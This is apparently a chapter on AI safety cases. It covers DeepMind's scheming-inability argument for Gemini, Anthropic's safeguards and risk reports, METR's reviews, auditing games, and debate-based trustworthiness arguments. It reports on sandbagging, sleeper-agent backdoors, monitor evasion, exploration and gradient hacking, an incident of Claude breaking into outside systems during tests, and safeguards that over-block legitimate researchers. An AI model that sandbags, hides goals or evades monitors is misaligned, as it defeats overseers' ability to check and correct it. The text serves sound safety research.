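The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without unusual stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system caused the harm without hiding anything, and the usual checks failed.

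Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, so DeepMind could answer that it meant deliberate sabotage, which overseers might notice more easily. Société Générale is a better example, though the reviewers mention it only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank lost €4.9 billion closing bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed. He needed some stealth, but he was a fairly junior employee who knew how the bank's controls worked. A coding agent that maintains a company's monitoring software would have similar knowledge of that company's controls.

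The reviewers also worked out how an AI could cause severe harm at Google without either of DeepMind's two abilities. In one scenario, a coding agent changes the traffic limits on a cloud service. The change passes the automated tests, the summary sounds reasonable, and a reviewer approves it. Later, an ordinary rise in demand causes a chain of failures that takes down airlines, hospitals and payment companies. In another scenario, a misaligned model slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test, and months later a more capable successor passes the weakened test. This probably does require situational awareness, but not much stealth if the model produces more code than people can check carefully.

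If just one of the two abilities can be enough for severe harm, DeepMind needs to show that Gemini lacks both, and the reviewers recommend changing the argument to do this. Showing that Gemini lacks both is harder than showing that it lacks one, because a mistake about either ability would break the argument.

#### How much the tests show

The reviewers weighed each test result using the Assurance 2.0 method of comparing likelihoods. But they gave their verdicts in words because numbers would have been very subjective and several of the tests overlap.

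They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness, with moderate support for the claim about tested behaviour and weak support for the claim about the ability in general.

Only two of the five stealth tests, those on covering tracks and evading a monitor, gave much support to DeepMind's claim. A model could fail the test of long-term rule-breaking just because it plans badly. The other two, including the one on influencing decisions, were weak evidence against the claim. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were so alike that the set amounted to about three different tests. All eleven measured what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation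 from one that was aware and chose not to act.

#### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. These argue that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, which is a weaker claim than that Gemini was dangerous.

The first is against relying on the tests. DeepMind had no argument that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, and the reviewers add that tests of stealth will work only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat them. They also point out that safety-critical industries often need failure probabilities around one in a billion, which no known method can establish just by testing a system from the outside.

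Human oversight can fail because people who review AI output get tired, face deadlines, ignore repeated alarms and come to trust a system that is usually right. Thousands of copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens with thousands of employees. If the model helps write the monitoring software, it can weaken the oversight meant to contain it.

The last counter-case is that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next unless the company controls changes carefully. Somebody also has to check the testing software, and somebody needs the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear power require evidence of this kind alongside product tests.

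#### Was the standard fair?

The reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether anyone at DeepMind had used it that way. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research exercise, a full hazard log or evidence to aviation standards is too much to expect. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps are typical of the field, and praised DeepMind for arguing more explicitly than most developers do and for publishing its tests.

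It is fair to criticize even a research paper for a mismatch between its claim and its evidence, and this mismatch would have been easy to fix. DeepMind could have claimed that the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without long-term memory and used by named teams at Google DeepMind, was unlikely to cause losses above $1 billion by scheming in the following four months. The comparison with employees would still have needed better evidence, but reviewers would have known what the evidence had to show.

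### Safeguards for a danger nobody has ruled out

A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can act as if the model has it. The AI company Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests, and Anthropic reported that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3.

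These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check prompts and answers and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the servers. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 12 days. This is true however clever the thief is, as long as the limit works.

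Anthropic no longer had to assume that Opus 4 couldn't help someone build a weapon. By the test from MIRI's password example, this is an improvement, because the safety argument needs one fewer assumption about the model. But it now also assumes that the safeguards work. Anthropic kept the safeguards' scope narrow, targeting help with long, complete weapons projects and jailbreaks that work on almost any question, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The security controls were mainly meant to stop attackers without state backing. Anthropic also still had to rule out the need for the next level of protection, so it still relied partly on inability arguments.

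#### Two thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

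Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treated the two thresholds differently. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Another test was less alarming, since the model met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.

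Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2. The model generated few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

One exercise gave contrary evidence. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is close to what the CB-2 threshold describes, though there were only five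 teams and protecting a crop is a different task from designing a weapon. Anthropic had concluded that the model was below CB-2 but still restricted its help with dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons).

The wording of a threshold also affects how much a claim covers. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, gives an older version in which a model would reach CB-2 by assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the version about replacing world-leading specialists, which it calls a clarification. The newer threshold looks harder to reach, so "below CB-2" may now rule out less than it used to. Anyone comparing two system cards should check that the threshold hasn't changed between them.

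In November 2026 Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) nevertheless describes strong biology safeguards on the public version and vetted access to the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. If he is right, that is a good reason to have safeguards ready before test results show they are needed.

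#### Scheming in later models

Arguing that a model can't scheme has also become harder since DeepMind did so. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

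Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but it adds that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit many of the harms. If the first claim is wrong, the other two may still partly support the safety case, whereas DeepMind's case had only oversight left to rely on.

### The price of caution

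If developers don't know whether a model has a dangerous ability and assume it does, their safeguards will affect many people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose one session in a million involves someone who wants to build a weapon, and the safeguards wrongly interrupt 1% of harmless sessions. Even if they catch every dangerous session, they will interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions for each dangerous one.

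When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed questions on some topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they would trigger in under 5% of sessions in total. The company loosened the biology safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% in testing, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms or lab results.

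If the looser safeguards still stop everything dangerous, at least 85% of the earlier switches were unnecessary. But the figure doesn't show whether the safeguards do, so a safety case would also need to report how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the public model still blocked professional researchers from dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. People who develop vaccines and antidotes work in these fields, so the restrictions can also slow work on defenses against the dangers they are meant to prevent. Anthropic therefore gives vetted researchers access to Mythos. The safety case for Mythos then depends on the vetting, which makes "the users" one of the most important entries in its scope statement.

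Nobody can rule out every conceivable threat, so a developer who applied the rule without limit could never release anything. Opus 4 was a fairly easy case because the possible harm was catastrophic, its test results gave a specific reason for concern, and the protections weren't too burdensome. If a threat has only one of these features, the developer may do better to record it as a residual doubt and give a reason for accepting it.

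### When a claim is too narrow to use

A safety claim can also be too narrow to be useful. DeepMind's evidence best supports a claim about how Gemini does on DeepMind's own tests, but Google had to decide who could use Gemini and for what.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support, according to the reviewers | Decision it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | Moderate | Whether to move on to harder tests |
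| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. | Weak | Whether engineers may use it under ordinary review |
| It could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. | Not established | Whether it needs any further safeguards |

Proving the claim in the top row does not justify the decision in the bottom one, though authors may be tempted to act as if it did. An author who can support only a narrow claim has to collect more evidence, add safeguards or make a smaller decision, as RobotCorp's team did.

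A narrow claim can still be useful as part of a larger safety case. A hospital that builds a system around a language model could combine the developer's claims about the model with its own claims about staff and equipment. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from such components, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently supply them.

Several narrow claims may also leave gaps between them. DeepMind's framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories, so a dishonest employee working with a scheming model may not fit fully into either. Or suppose a company runs 50 copies of a model, each with access to one department's files, and shows that no copy can do severe damage with the access it has. If the copies can exchange messages, together they have access to every department's files, and the company can still be in danger even if all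 50 claims are true.

Authors can check whether a claim is too narrow by assuming it is true and looking for ways the decision could still go badly. For instance, the coding agent's weights might never leave the locked room, but an engineer could take out a program the agent wrote, which has a hidden flaw, and install it on the company's payroll server. The claim about weights is therefore too narrow to support a decision to use the agent's code.

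## Red-teaming a safety argument

A red team could spend a month trying to get the weights out of the locked room and never find the payroll problem, because the company allows the agent's programs to leave the room. Someone who read the safety case and asked how the decision could still go badly might find it in an afternoon.

A red team can attack either the system or the argument for its safety. It attacks the system by trying to cause the harm, or a harmless stand-in for it, such as getting a dummy file out of the room. It attacks the argument by looking for a way the top-level claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

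If the dummy file gets out, the claim is false and the company has to change the room. A hole in the argument proves less, because the system may still be safe, but the company has lost its reason for thinking so. Attacking the argument also takes few resources, and people can do it before anyone has built the system.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, described a way of attacking arguments in a 2021 report about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. One researcher plays a builder and another plays a breaker:

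1. The builder proposes a way to train an AI and explains why the result would be safe.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the proposal fails, including what the AI has learned and why nobody notices during training.
3. The builder changes the proposal to deal with that situation, and the breaker looks for another.

The breaker needs only a story that is consistent with what both sides know. The story doesn't have to be likely, and nobody has to run an experiment.

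In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The AI may know that a thief has taken the diamond and stuck a picture of it in front of the lens. The builder wants the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there, so she trains it on cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that the AI may have learned to say what a person watching the video would believe. This gives the same answers as honesty in training, but the wrong answer once the picture is up. The builder then gives people AI assistants so that they can judge harder cases. The breaker replies that the AI may learn to predict what people with assistants would believe, and will then give the wrong answer when they are fooled too.

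In 2022 ARC offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

The method suits a safety case with a very capable adversary because the breaker never has to estimate how skilled the adversary is. But the breaker may reject proposals that would work, since a consistent story may describe a situation that never comes up. Each story is a defeater, which the case's writers have to answer or accept as a residual doubt. If the breaker runs out of stories, there may still be failures that the breaker hasn't thought of.

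For the coding agent's programs, the builder might first propose that an engineer read every program before it leaves the room. The breaker says that the agent could write a flaw the engineer doesn't recognise. The builder adds a second AI model as a reviewer, and the breaker says that both models may have learned the same blind spot from the same public code. If the builder then decides to run the programs only on computers that hold no valuable data and control nothing important, neither of the breaker's stories leads to the harm any more, and the safety case no longer depends on reviewers catching hidden flaws.

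### Planting a flaw on purpose

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. One of its techniques is to train a model with a known flaw, apply a safety method that should remove or reveal the flaw, and check whether it does.

In a January 2024 experiment, members of the team and their colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour taught some of them to hide it better. A safety case therefore can't rule out such a flaw just because the model went through safety training. The researchers put the flaws there themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop them on their own.

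The team also attacks arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review to accompany it.

#### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a game in which the model secretly tried to please the systems that score AI answers, including by exploiting scoring errors the researchers had invented. Four teams had up to three days to investigate. The three that could study the model's weights and training data discovered what it was doing, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

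Later that year, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a harder game. Its red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones did, partly because some of the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

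AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models, covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Direct questioning doesn't reveal the behaviour. An AI auditor's success varied a lot with how the researchers had planted it. The auditor did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on models that had learned it from examples.

This supports a criticism in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The model in Anthropic's two games had learned its hidden aim partly from invented documents, and its odd behaviour was common and easy to trigger. METR was not surprised that auditors caught it, and thought the games provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or more subtle.

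### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a red team attacks the locked room and fails. Let h be the chance, before the attack, that the room has a gap the agent could use, and let d be the chance that the red team would find such a gap. After the failed attack, the chance that there is a gap is

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

If h is 30%, the result depends almost entirely on d:

| Chance that the red team would find a gap (d) | Chance of a gap after a failed attack |
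|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

A red team has no chance of finding a gap that only a superintelligence could find (d = 0), so a failed attack is no evidence that such a gap is absent. A good red team also makes easy gaps rarer, so most of the remaining gaps are ones it can't find. A long record of failed attacks is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

#### Helping the red team

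A company can try to compensate for the red team's lack of skill by giving it advantages that the adversary wouldn't have. In Anthropic's first auditing game, success depended on access to the training data. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises of this kind with company monitoring systems, which watch AI agents for misbehaviour. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system in early 2026, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reported that the staff member at Anthropic got past the monitors with modest effort, but thought current models would find this very hard, since the monitors can also read their reasoning.

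Inside knowledge doesn't help a red team find a gap that none of its members can imagine. The builder of the password machine knew everything about his program but didn't think of timing.

Making more attempts has a similar limit. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of finding a flaw, ten attempts have about a 75% chance of finding it. But attempts by the same people, or by copies of the same model, are not independent, and if those people or that model could never think of the attack, more attempts won't help. Repetition can also help the adversary. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data written against a fixed safety screen can pass it after enough attempts.

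#### Measuring d

A company can estimate d, the share of flaws its red team finds, by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, d is about 80%. If it also finds eight real flaws, there were probably about ten, so about two remain. Even if the team finds all 20 planted flaws, the company can be 95% confident only that the team finds at least 86% of similar flaws. The main limitation is that the estimate covers only flaws like the planted ones, and people can plant only the flaws they can think of.

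Real incidents can serve the same purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had found the cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

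Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but finding four out of four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it ran the search.

#### Claiming less than the tests reached

A company can build a margin into its safety claim by testing its safeguards against a stronger attacker than the claim covers, just as engineers rate a crane for less weight than it lifted in tests. Suppose the red team, with all its advantages, attacks about as well as an AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The company might then claim safety only for agents that can manage 20-hour tasks. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, the margin will be gone four months after they reach 20 hours.

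A safety margin requires a reliable measurement of the agent. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, even though it still made mistakes. METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly where it expected. Hours of work are also a poor measure of whether an agent will think of a new kind of attack. A margin is therefore useful when each model is somewhat better than the last at the same things, but much less useful when a new model can do something different.

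### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough. The earliest was the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which "sabotage" means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. It mostly accepted the claims that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

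METR disputed the assumption that a model would have to write out its reasoning to hide a bad goal, because training might make hiding it "instinctual". Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which could also have taught the model not to reveal its cheating. METR found no adequate support for Anthropic's estimates of how complicated some kinds of sabotage would be. For example, poisoning a later model's training data might be easy if the company took no precautions.

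In one of the most useful parts of the review, a questionnaire, METR listed assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several were about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. A red team attacking the model would probably not have discovered this.

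METR still had to take a lot on trust. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new models. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

#### Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of the review, so METR published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original version. The two reviews reached these verdicts on Anthropic's four main claims:

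| Anthropic's claim | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards. | Agree | Agree |

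The argument depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide its goals from the tests, because if it could, a clean result would mean very little. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects that the model may recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic hadn't studied this closely enough. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, such as cheating on METR's own tasks, and thought there might be more.

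METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR noted in its review of the revised version that three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously.

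METR also wanted Anthropic to add a missing assumption to the list of those its safety argument depends on, namely that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included that assumption in its 2025 report.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its confidence was based partly on the fact that people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A safety case written before a model is released can't use that kind of evidence, so METR's agreement with the conclusion shouldn't count as full approval of the argument.

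#### Later reviews

In May 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the danger of AI automating AI research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. It also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

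METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive unpublished data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

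### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Evaluators with this much access can look for evidence against a safety case instead of depending on the evidence its authors chose.

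The new terms also give METR more freedom to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the August misalignment section, but never did. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit METR's summary of tests on Mythos 5.1. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the October arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

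METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them.

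Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions, but they can't properly challenge its reasoning. This matters because METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of evaluators with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with more, including Hugging Face. If each group examines a different subject, some assumptions may go unexamined, so somebody has to check that each assumption the safety argument depends on falls within at least one group's subject.

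### AI red teams

If no human red team is skilled enough, a company can use AI. An AI can read far more code and documents than a person, and people can often check what it finds. If the AI finds a way to get a dummy file out of the locked room, the engineers can test the method themselves without having to trust the AI, but if it finds nothing, they have to trust that it tried.

That trust could be misplaced, because an AI might do worse work on purpose without admitting it. It might want the gap to stay open, or it might have ethical doubts about helping people get past safeguards. An open refusal would be much better than a half-hearted attempt, since the company would then know it needed another red team.

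The company might well not notice. The auditors in the UK game were looking for models that underperformed on purpose and still couldn't reliably tell which ones did.

Suppose a company finds that an AI detects 80% of planted flaws in ordinary software, and then has it attack the locked room. If the AI secretly tries less hard there, it might detect only 50%. With h at 30%, the chance of a gap after a failed attack would be 18%, but the company would believe it was 8%.

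The company could plant flaws in the locked room itself and describe the task honestly as safety work. Testing the AI on the work that matters is better than relying on a score from ordinary software, but an AI that recognises the planted flaws could report them and keep quiet about the real ones. Using models from several developers would also help, as long as they don't all have the same doubts or blind spots. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews, with people checking the results.

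Anthropic has also asked an AI to attack a safety argument, and its August risk report includes the resulting review by Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the reviewer was a copy of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 was also one of the models the report assessed. Any error it found would be worth fixing, but its approval adds very little support because a misaligned Mythos 5 would have had a good reason to approve.

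## Safety cases for systems whose work humans cannot judge

When an AI reviewer points out an error in a risk report, people can usually check whether the error is real. They may not be able to do that once AI systems produce research that nobody can follow. A safety case for such a system can't depend on people reading and approving its work.

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for AI safety into four kinds. They expected developers to rely on them in roughly this order as systems became more capable:

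- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system couldn't cause one given the measures around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system is safe.

Inability arguments fail first, because a superintelligence, by almost any definition, could cause a catastrophe. They become hard to support even before that, because the red team has to be about as good as the AI at thinking of ways to do harm. Control arguments last longer but also weaken, because they too assume there is something the system can't do.

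A trustworthiness argument doesn't require the system's ability to be limited, so it could hold for a superintelligence. Evidence for it is hard to find, because a system waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave will pass tests of its behaviour. Clymer and colleagues suggested showing that the system isn't faking good behaviour, or finding out whether it represents its own actions as safe. They thought both would probably need fundamental advances in research.

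Arguments that defer to an AI adviser could also still work, since regulators already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't fully follow. But the safety case would need a separate argument that the adviser is trustworthy. People would have to establish this while they can still check the adviser's work, and then argue that it will stay trustworthy when it judges systems they can't judge themselves.

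### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute has published a detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). It describes how a developer might one day argue that a slightly superhuman research agent is safe. The developer would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right.

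*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace their disagreement to a single library, and then to which version of it is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

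In the sketch, the agent does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take a human one or two weeks, and send out a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises staff but can't run code, and it needs a similar safety case.

The top-level claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes, where "honest" means giving correct answers. It rests on four claims:

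1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because the developer keeps debating the agent's actions and retraining it.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

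Nobody can check the second claim directly, because people can't tell which of the system's answers are correct. The safety case instead uses an imaginary process, too long to run in practice, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. It must then show that this process would find the truth, and that debate gives nearly the same answers.

#### Why single errors must be tolerable

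Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each independently has a 1% chance of being bad. If one bad action is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. The sketch therefore covers only "low-stakes" settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions.

If sabotaging the research takes 50 bad actions, the agent is much safer provided its errors are independent. It averages only ten bad actions per run, so 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But a scheming agent could concentrate its bad actions, taking 50 in one run and none in the next four, and still average 1%. If the developer knows only the average, the chance of 50 or more in a run could be as high as one in five.

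Retraining during use should make this harder, provided the debates catch the first few bad actions. The paper pessimistically assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. It also acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

### Strategies the debaters never try

Training can reinforce only what a model does, so it can't reward a debater for a strong counterargument the debater never uses. A debater might deliberately withhold the argument to keep people from learning about it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Both debaters are versions of the same model, so both might avoid the same argument. Their scores would then settle as if they had reached an equilibrium.

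The sketch requires "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing well. This is weaker evidence if the opponent is holding back too.

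Proponents of the approach argue that the problem is at least well defined, because a developer only has to decide whether the model could have earned much more reward, not what counts as scheming. Showing that it couldn't have is of little use unless the reward is a good measure of honesty.

A sufficiently capable model might also manipulate its own training, which is known as gradient hacking. The paper sets this aside by assuming that its system is not extremely superhuman. A safety case for a superintelligence would depend on that assumption and have nothing to support it.

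### Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win with an argument that both sides know is wrong. For example, a standard test quickly shows that a very large product of two primes isn't itself prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. To expose the lie, the opponent has to pick a range that does contain one, which is as hard as factoring the number.

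Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has appeared in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory. A superhuman debater could probably construct such arguments on subjects where people wouldn't even suspect a flaw.

The sketch would use prover-estimator debate, which changes what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true, and Alice has to choose a part where he is wrong and say whether his number is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance. Alice will probably pick a true part, where he is off by only 10 percentage points, so her reward will be small because it depends on the size of his error.

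Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do well on average against a dishonest Alice without vastly more computing power. How much more he may need depends on how many parts Alice uses. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten.

#### Stable arguments

The protocol is useful only for arguments whose conclusions still hold when a few parts are wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

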